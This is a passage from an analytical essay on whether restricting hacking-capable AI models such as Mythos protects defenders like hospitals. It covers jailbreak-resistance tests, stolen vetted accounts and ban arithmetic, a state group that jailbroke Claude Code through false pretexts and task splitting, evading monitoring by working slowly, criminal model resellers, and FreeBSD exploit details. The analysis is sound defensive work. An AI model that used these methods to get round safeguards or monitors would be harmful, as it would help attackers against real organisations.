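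A universal jailbreak would be much more useful to a criminal than the one Amazon found. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has tried to measure how long experts need to find one. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But some models were becoming harder to jailbreak. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

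In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Those times are for requests for help with biological weapons, which developers had guarded most heavily. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, so we can't assume the 40-fold increase applies to hacking. He also found that a model's general ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Models got harder to jailbreak because developers worked on it, so a developer that doesn't do that work will sell a capable model with weak safeguards.

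Developers have since worked hard on safeguards against the use of their models for hacking. Before Fable 5's launch, AISI, the US government, private firms and Anthropic staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found only two jailbreaks, each limited to one task. In a separate automated test, the attacking software could go back and try again whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8, mostly on simple tasks.

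OpenAI automated much of its search for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, it used computing equivalent to over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks. For its next general model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four outside firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the exact rules of the safeguards, which customers can't see.

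OpenAI's searches succeeded with the rules visible, so some of Astra's resistance to outsiders may come from hiding them. OpenAI tests this way to find weaknesses before attackers do, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. The company still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

The results above cover only the two most careful companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, measuring how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, which most amateur criminals could afford. Anthropic's and OpenAI's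 efforts therefore protect the hospital only to the extent that the easily jailbroken models are worse at hacking than theirs.

### Why the layers do not simply multiply

Suppose an identity check, a classifier and monitoring each stop 90 percent of attempts at misuse. If they fail independently, only 0.1 percent of attempts get through all three. But one stolen vetted account may defeat both the identity check and the classifier. In that case only the monitoring is left, and 10 percent of attempts get through.

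Even a few stolen accounts make a large difference to the total. If 1 percent of the attempts come from stolen vetted accounts, the overall share that succeeds is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

so that 1 percent of attempts produces about half of the successes. If 10 percent of attempts come from stolen vetted accounts, the overall share rises to about 1.1 percent, and those accounts produce more than nine in ten of the successes. At that point, a better classifier on the public service would hardly reduce misuse, and the developer would do better to spend the money on protecting its approved customers' accounts.

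The assumption that one account can defeat two layers is plausible. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit. It completed 2.4 percent on the general service and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. The increase is deliberate, because defenders need those exploits to check which flaws are real. But it makes a stolen Blue account more useful to a thief than the results for advanced attack work suggest. Astra completed only 3.5 percent of that work for Blue customers, so the thief could get working demonstrations of flaws but would usually have to do the rest of the attack without Astra's help.

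OpenAI includes "compromised trusted identities" among the threats it plans for. It first offered Astra through Daybreak to a limited set of organisations and kept its full production safeguards running for them. This makes the safeguards more independent of the access restrictions, but it also brings back some of the refusals that defenders complain about.

Attackers can also try more than once, but bans limit how many attempts they get from each account. Suppose each attempt on an ordinary account has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 10 percent chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before the ban and would need about 100 accounts, on average, to succeed once. Without bans, the attacker could keep trying on a single account. If each attempt on a stolen vetted account has a 10 percent chance of success, and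 the chance of a ban after each failure is the same, the attacker has about a 53 percent chance of succeeding before the ban.

Needing a hundred accounts would be a serious obstacle for an amateur, but not for an organisation like the reseller network that ran 20,000. This model is simplified, since a real attacker learns from each failure and a real developer can link accounts that behave alike. Still, it suggests that the cost of a new account matters about as much as the strength of the classifier. Halving the classifier's failure rate would double the number of accounts an attacker needs, which would raise the attacker's spending as much as doubling the price of each account.

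### What monitoring has caught

The most serious misuse that a developer has reported stopping began with ordinary accounts and a jailbreak. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

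Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. At the peak, the agent was making thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace no human hackers could match. Over the next ten days the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned affected organisations and the authorities. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

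The model's training and the account checks failed to stop a capable state group. Monitoring led to bans only after the group had broken into some organisations, though the bans may have made a large difference for the rest. The attackers gave themselves away by working so fast. A group working at a tenth of the speed would have been harder to spot, but it would also have lost much of the benefit of using an AI agent.

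If monitoring shows that an account looks risky, OpenAI can also take milder steps than a ban. It can make Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from the account, watch the account more closely, or ask the user to apply for vetted access. These options let OpenAI act on weaker suspicions, because a hospital's security tester flagged by mistake loses some help but keeps the account. Businesses that build products on Astra can label each request by user, so OpenAI can block one abuser without cutting off everyone else.

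Nobody outside the companies can say what share of misuse the monitoring catches. The companies can disclose only the campaigns they notice, and a patient attacker who spreads work over many accounts is the hardest to detect. The Mythos Preview group, which avoided hacking tasks, used the model for about two weeks before the press reported it. Still, Anthropic could see the espionage campaign in its own records and tell the victims they were under attack. If those attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have had records to check.

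## Do attackers need the restricted models?

An attacker who runs a downloaded model escapes the developer's monitoring, but this helps only if the model is good enough for the attack. By late 2026, that depended on the task. Cheap models could spot some of the flaws that Mythos Preview became famous for finding, at least when someone gave them the right code to examine. Far fewer could turn a flaw in well-defended software into a working attack. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5 was released.

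### Finding, confirming and exploiting

An attacker who starts with a program's source code has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, and write an exploit for it. Anthropic used a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system to show what Mythos Preview could do, and that flaw illustrates how different these tasks are.

The faulty code handles credentials for file sharing over a network. It sets aside 128 bytes of memory, writes 32 bytes of its own, and then copies a credential sent by another computer into the remaining 96. The credential can be up to 400 bytes long, and the code never checks whether it fits, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end of that memory.

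Finding the flaw means noticing one missing check in a huge amount of code. Confirming it means verifying that nothing elsewhere in the system limits the credential's length. Exploiting it means choosing the extra bytes so that the machine runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Mythos Preview's instructions for taking over the machine were more than 1,000 bytes long, so the model split them across 15 requests.

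A defender only has to find and confirm a flaw before repairing it. An attacker also needs an exploit, but can skip finding and confirming the flaw if somebody has already published it.

### Showing a model where to look

AISLE's experiments of April 2026 tested mainly the first job, and in an easy form. Fort isolated the faulty FreeBSD function and showed it to eight models, with a note that the credential came from the network and that its sender set the length. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including a small open model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

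The second flaw, which had survived for 27 years in the networking code of another operating system, OpenBSD, was harder. To find it, a model has to recognize that very large sequence numbers can wrap round, so that one number passes two checks that should contradict each other. AISLE told the models in its prompt to consider this wraparound, but only one of the eight, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full chain of reasoning. Another, Qwen3 32B, called the code robust.

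Fort also asked models how to fit an attack of over 1,000 bytes into the 304 bytes available in FreeBSD. None proposed splitting it across requests, as Mythos Preview had done. Several suggested other methods that looked plausible, but nobody tested them.

After AISLE published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the broken and the repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the broken code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Models that called all code flawed would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the broken code, so the eight-out-of-eight result is less impressive than it looks.

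False alarms are a serious problem because most code is fine. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model finds all ten but also flags 10 percent of the others. It reports 1,009 flaws, of which about 1 percent are real. At an hour per report, checking them all would take one person about 25 weeks. Mythos Preview seems to do much better. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of its reports on open-source software and confirmed 1,726, or 91 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, so the overall rate could be lower.

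In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the code-scanning company Semgrep made the task harder by asking models to search the whole file. It tested three leading commercial models and two it counts as open-source, with eight attempts each. None gave a complete and correct account of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, naming the right function and part of the cause in two of eight attempts. When Semgrep showed the models only the faulty function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in most attempts. The OpenBSD flaw was still difficult, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it all eight times.

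The two companies' results are compatible because much of the difficulty is knowing where to look, and AISLE had already done that search for the models. The hospital's risk depends on whether an attacker can automate the search.

Attackers can use public models to find some of the flaws that Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, found. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a public model divided each file into parts (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent examined each part. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced two other Mythos findings, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

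Vidoc still chose files that it knew contained a flaw, and its results do not count false alarms from the other parts of those files. The two models it used are commercial, so a criminal would need an account and might run into safeguards. Vidoc, AISLE and Semgrep all sell flaw-finding products, so they gain if customers believe that a good system matters more than the best model.

### Can a good system replace Mythos?

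Fort went further in June, writing in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE matched Mythos at finding new flaws while using widely available models. He said he was not claiming that it matched Mythos at writing exploits. FreeBSD's public advisories credited AISLE and Anthropic with finding three vulnerabilities each. The April release of the encryption software OpenSSL credited AISLE with five, one of them jointly with Anthropic.

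The software's maintainers had confirmed that these flaws were real, which makes them better evidence than tests on old bugs. But the credits do not show how much time or money each company spent, and AISLE's specialists had been scanning such software since 2025. Their success shows that experts can find real flaws without Mythos, but it is much weaker evidence of what an amateur could do with a downloaded model.

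*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) has a similar difficulty. Its system found all nine test flaws with assistance and none autonomously. The assistance drew on months of design work, so a supporter of restrictions could say that a typical attacker without Mythos has no usable substitute. The paper replies that the attackers who worry governments, such as state groups and organised criminals, already have experts, and that anyone can copy such a system once somebody publishes it. This is convincing for those attackers, but restricting Mythos remains useful against amateurs until a usable system is public.

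XBOW, a security company that sells automated penetration tests (attacks that customers order on their own systems), tested models on a task closer to a real break-in. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how XBOW set up web applications with known flaws and counted a success only if the AI system proved within 80 actions that it could use the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when both could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

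XBOW also found that removing access to the running website hurt results more than removing the source code. Many flaws come from how an organisation has configured and combined its software, and don't show up in the code. An attacker can probe a hospital's public website but usually can't read the code of a system the hospital wrote itself. Mythos Preview's greatest strength, reading source code, is therefore less useful against that kind of system than against open-source software.

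In XBOW's tests, giving a cheaper model more time could produce better results than Mythos Preview for less money. Semgrep later tested models on a single type of flaw, the kind that lets a patient see someone else's record by changing a number in a web address. According to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model found more of these flaws than Mythos, with fewer false alarms, for $4.29 a run. This comparison is rough because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and Mythos was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

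A low price per run can also be misleading. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues for comparing the cost of the whole process at the same quality, because a cheap model that raises more false alarms makes checking more expensive. Suppose each report costs $100 to check and two models each find ten real flaws. If the cheap model costs $50 to run and produces 1,000 reports, the total is about $10,000 per real flaw. If the strong model costs $5,000 to run and produces 11 reports, the total is $610 per real flaw. Attackers need only one working exploit, and they can avoid much of the checking if their system can write exploits, since an exploit that works proves the flaw is real.

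Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell how far ahead the model was at finding flaws. Companies in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on the search. When Mythos Preview scanned curl, a data-transfer program that several AI tools had already checked, only one of its five reports was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

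### From a crash to a takeover

The best public evidence on exploit writing comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of them, which gives some idea of the difficulty. The model gets V8's source code, a description of the flaw and the repair, and it has 300 turns to build an attack with all of V8's normal defences switched on.

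Earlier tests often counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley instead measured 16 abilities, grouped into five steps, and had a program check each one.

| Step | What the model has achieved | Models that got there |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The faulty code runs | Public models, on nearly every flaw |
| Trigger | The flaw causes a crash or another visible error | Public models, routinely on some types of flaw |
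| Control inside the sandbox | The model can read or change memory within V8's protected area | Several public models, on some flaws |
| Escape | The model can read or change memory outside that area | Mythos Preview on over half the flaws, GPT-5.5 on at least one |
| Takeover | The attacker's own code runs | Mythos Preview on 16 to 18 flaws, GPT-5.5 on one or two |

The counts vary a little with the software around the model and with which runs an analyst combines. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, count 21 takeovers for Mythos Preview by including runs in which the test software reminded the model how many turns it had left. They work for Anthropic, which tested its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. By any of these counts, the restricted model achieved far more takeovers than any public one.

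Cheng and colleagues also report results from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way within two hours each, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Some of the software's defences were off in these tests.

Both benchmarks give the model a known flaw, so neither measures how well it finds new ones. They are still relevant to a hospital that installs patches late, because once a supplier publishes a patch, an attacker can study it to learn what the flaw was. A model in ExploitBench starts with roughly the same information.

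Many targets are also much easier to attack than Chrome. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a post on a sceptical commentator's blog, outside researchers asked Opus 4.6 to attack the FreeBSD flaw three days after FreeBSD had published it. The model produced two working exploits in about four hours. FreeBSD did not randomise its kernel's memory layout, and the faulty function lacked a common protection against this type of overflow, so the attack was easier than one on V8. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, likewise thinks that public models can probably exploit less hardened software.

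A hospital has both kinds of software. Its browsers update themselves and have strong defences, so an attacker might well need a model like Mythos to break into them. An old file server or infusion pump is more like FreeBSD, or even less well defended, so a weaker model may be enough to break into it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute measures the lag by finding a closed model that scores about the same as an open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

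The figure is a range partly because the institute uses two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as working out what a finished program does or breaking into a web application, the best open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a cyber range lacks hacking skill or just can't keep track of a long task.

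Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who got past the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again.

In July the institute could not say how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had matched only closed models released before the April jump in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If that jump was hard to copy, open-weight models could fall further behind.

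### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

An early test suggested that the best models' cyber capabilities were hard to copy. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, shortly before releasing its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while those models averaged 76.2 percent.

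Those scores count partial progress, and the gap was wider for full takeovers. Kimi K3 achieved none on the 41 flaws, whereas the leading American models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which no model had done before April.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests the safeguards may help explain the gap, because they leave few examples of advanced attacks for distillation. If so, restrictions also delay attackers by making open-weight models worse at hacking. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

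The gap between open-weight and restricted models closed quickly on one kind of task. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new cyber ranges. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first range, a small company network called Doing Life, in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished.

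Each model made ten attempts, too few to show which is better. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and for two out of ten the range is about 3 to 56 percent. The results do support the institute's more modest conclusion that the two perform comparably.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or modify it. A successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and each failure cost the same amount, an attacker with the same success rate would pay about $140 per success. That is still trivial compared with what a criminal could demand from a hospital.

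Moonshot said it tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Either the cut was too small, or a model can pick up much of its hacking skill from general training in coding and planning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites the institute's earlier suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general improvement in these areas. If so, developers will find it hard to release an open-weight model that is very good at programming but poor at hacking.

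The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. The Last Ones lacked defensive software, and its designers deliberately left a path for the attacker. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes Doing Life as more realistic, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. But it still has no human defenders. In a real hospital, someone might notice an alert halfway through the attack and disconnect the machine. A small hospital may have nobody watching at night, which would make the range a closer match.

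The test also measured attacks on networks, not exploit writing, which Kimi K3 had done badly in July. An attacker can get through many networks by using stolen passwords, poor configuration and published flaws. So the December result does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can break out of Chrome's defences as Mythos Preview did.

Open-weight models had not caught up with the newest closed ones either. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held at four to seven months while open-weight models had become more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the closed models' December 2026 level in 2027.

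### What criminals sell each other

Some sellers advertise AI models made for crime. If the advertisements were true, attackers would need neither restricted nor open-weight models. The best-known, WormGPT, appeared on a hacking forum in 2023. Its seller said it used GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, with extra training on malware. The security company SlashNext tried it and got a persuasive email in which a supposed chief executive pressed an employee to pay an invoice. Writing such emails is useful for fraud but has little to do with finding software flaws. The seller closed the service that August, and others took over the name.

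Later products were often other companies' models sold under new names. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services called WormGPT. One was xAI's Grok and the other was Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, each with instructions that made it ignore its safeguards. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence team reported that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a private, self-hosted model, relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

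A buyer of such a service mostly pays for a jailbreak and some convenience. The service is no better at hacking than the model behind it, and if that model is hosted, its developer can still find and close the account. These products are therefore poor evidence that criminals have built their own equivalent of Mythos.

The more capable criminal tools of 2026, like the one that connected to Symantec's decoy, were programs that direct a model through an attack. The operators of that tool had not built a model. These programs become more dangerous whenever their operators can use a better model, and since November they have been able to download one that matches Mythos 5 on the institute's ranges.

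### How long a restriction stays useful

Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so the restriction kept Mythos-level ability to attack simulated networks out of freely downloadable models for about seven months. In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available within six to 12 months, and on this task it took about six.

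A rival's hosted model can shorten a restriction's useful life much more. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by the end of April, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. An attacker who could jailbreak GPT-5.5 therefore had to wait about three weeks for a model nearly as good at this task.

The ability to write exploits may take longer to spread. More than three months after Project Glasswing launched, the best open-weight model had not achieved a single full takeover on ExploitBench. The restriction was still denying people who relied on open-weight models some ability to attack heavily defended software.

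The open-weight lag also measures only the time between releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates this from the time an attacker needs to switch to the new model and the time until an attack or a defence is in use. Switching takes effort because the best open-weight models are very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of nearly 50 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most people who run models on their own hardware have to use smaller, weaker ones.

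This keeps out an amateur with a laptop, but a criminal group can rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company that monitors its customers carefully might catch some attacks. But many companies can host the same model, so a banned customer can move to another. For organised criminals, switching probably adds only weeks to the lag.

The hospital in the earlier example needed seven months to install a repair. With an open-weight lag of four to seven months, it would finish up to three months after attackers could download a model as good as the restricted one. If attackers took another month to put that model to use, the hospital would be exposed for two months at worst and would finish a month early at best. Each new generation of models starts a new lag, but the lag protects only against that generation's new abilities. A flaw that an older model can find stays dangerous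 until the hospital repairs it.

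## Do defenders use the time that restriction buys?

The hospital in the earlier example repaired its flaw in seven months. Real repair times vary widely, and a supplier may fix one flaw in days and leave another for years. The number of flaws defenders repair before attackers catch up depends on how long restriction delays the attackers, how fast repairs are made, and what share of defenders take part.

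### A simple model of delay and repair

Suppose defenders repair a constant fraction of the remaining flaws every month. If a repair takes τ months on average, the share of flaws still open after t months is e^(−t/τ), where e is about 2.718. Attackers get an equivalent AI model after a lag of L months, by which time defenders have repaired 1 − e^(−L/τ) of the flaws they know about. Multiplying by d, the share of systems whose defenders take part, gives:

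share repaired in time = d × (1 − e^(−L/τ))

If repairs take nine months on average, for example, defenders repair about 10.5 percent of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, they have repaired 49 percent of the original flaws in time. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Lag (L) | Average repair time (τ) | Defenders taking part (d) | Share repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
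| 6 months | 9 months | All | 49% |
| 4 months | 9 months | All | 36% |
| 6 months | 3 months | All | 86% |
| 6 months | 9 months | Half | 24% |
| 12 months | 9 months | Half | 37% |
| 6 months | 3 months | Half | 43% |

Halving the repair time helps exactly as much as doubling the lag, because only the ratio between them matters. Lengthening the lag or shortening the repair time has diminishing returns, but raising participation does not, so the same proportional improvement helps most when it is in participation. For example, if half the defenders take part and 24 percent of all flaws are repaired in time, doubling the lag raises that share to 37 percent, while doubling participation raises it to 49 percent. If half the defenders never take part, even an endless lag protects only half the systems.

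But repair time probably has the most room to improve. A developer can do little to lengthen the lag, because its rivals decide when to release their own models. Defenders with enough staff can cut a nine-month repair to three months, and in the table that helps more than a full year's lag.

The formula is too optimistic in several ways. For example, it treats a repair as one step, but the supplier has to write a patch before the hospital can install it. If writing the patch takes three months on average and installing it takes four, defenders finish 51 percent of repairs within six months, compared with the 58 percent the formula gives for a single step that averages seven months.

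A high repair rate doesn't make an organization safe, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose a hospital has 20 serious flaws and an 86 percent chance of repairing each in time. If the repairs are independent, its chance of repairing all 20 is only about 5 percent. Repairs still help, because they leave an attacker fewer flaws to choose from, and an attacker often needs several in combination.

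Finally, the formula assumes that the average repair time stays the same however many flaws people report. But repairs take longer when a programme finds flaws faster than people can fix them. If a maintainer, someone who looks after an open-source program, can fix six flaws a month but starts receiving ten, the backlog reaches 24 after six months, and a new report then waits four months before the maintainer looks at it.

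### Firefox and curl

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, more than in all of 2025, when it fixed 20 to 30 a month. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of the 423 to Mythos Preview, all of them fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, roughly a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for about 308 of the flaws, or 73 percent.

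Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate and 11 low. It did not check whether each flaw could be used in a real attack, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox.

Mozilla's work is the best public example of defenders using a head start well, but Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the result. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, when Mozilla was using public models such as Opus 4.6. Mozilla was also improving the software that directs the models, checks their findings and discards duplicates. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and a small supplier of hospital software with access to the same model might have nobody to do that work.

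Mozilla's repairs did not remove every flaw in Firefox. In November, OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown flaws, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that Mozilla rated them high severity and began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. The model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but probably not all of them are. Even if defenders repair every flaw that one generation of models can find, the next generation can find more.

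The usual counterexample is curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reports that Mythos Preview found only one flaw, a minor one. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan led to a release with 18 security fixes, the most in any curl update. Fourteen of the flaws were low severity and four were medium. Mythos Preview had missed these flaws or passed over them, so defenders also make progress without depending on one restricted model.

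### Many reports and few confirmed repairs

Anthropic reported in May that it and its Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed, but it gave indirect signs of progress, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches.

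More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic said the number was low because most maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day period before a flaw is made public, some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

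Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings since then. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 202 repaired flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that by November the ledger listed only 15 more repairs, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. At the end of that month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's figure of 629 confirmed repairs.

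| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Confirmed repairs | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| May (Anthropic) | 530 high or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| September (Garrity) | 2,298 flaws in the ledger, reported to maintainers and not withdrawn | 202 | 9% |
| Early November (VulnCheck) | 7,349 findings made public | 217 | 3% |
| Late November (EconoTimes) | 5,087 flaws in 680 projects | 629 | 12% |

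The rows count different things, and the ledger seems to miss many repairs. If Anthropic counted the same way in September and late November, maintainers completed about 200 repairs during the autumn, not 15. VulnCheck also compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings and gets less than 1 percent. That comparison shows how far reporting lags behind discovery, but it is unfair to the maintainers because most of those findings had probably never reached them.

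Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that "almost none" of the vulnerabilities "has been patched" and that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Part of the explanation is that the public record omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Since these partners run much of the world's software, the missing repairs could easily outnumber the visible ones. But outsiders can't check that, so the partners' results are weak evidence for the programme until somebody publishes them.

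Anthropic also says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, but that average presumably covers only finished patches. If it applied to every flaw they received, they would repair 98 percent within eight weeks. The late-November figures suggest a much longer wait. If maintainers had had the 5,087 flaws for three months on average, repairing 12 percent of them in that time would correspond to an average repair time of nearly two years. Unannounced repairs would shorten that estimate, but they would have to be very common to bring it down to a few months.

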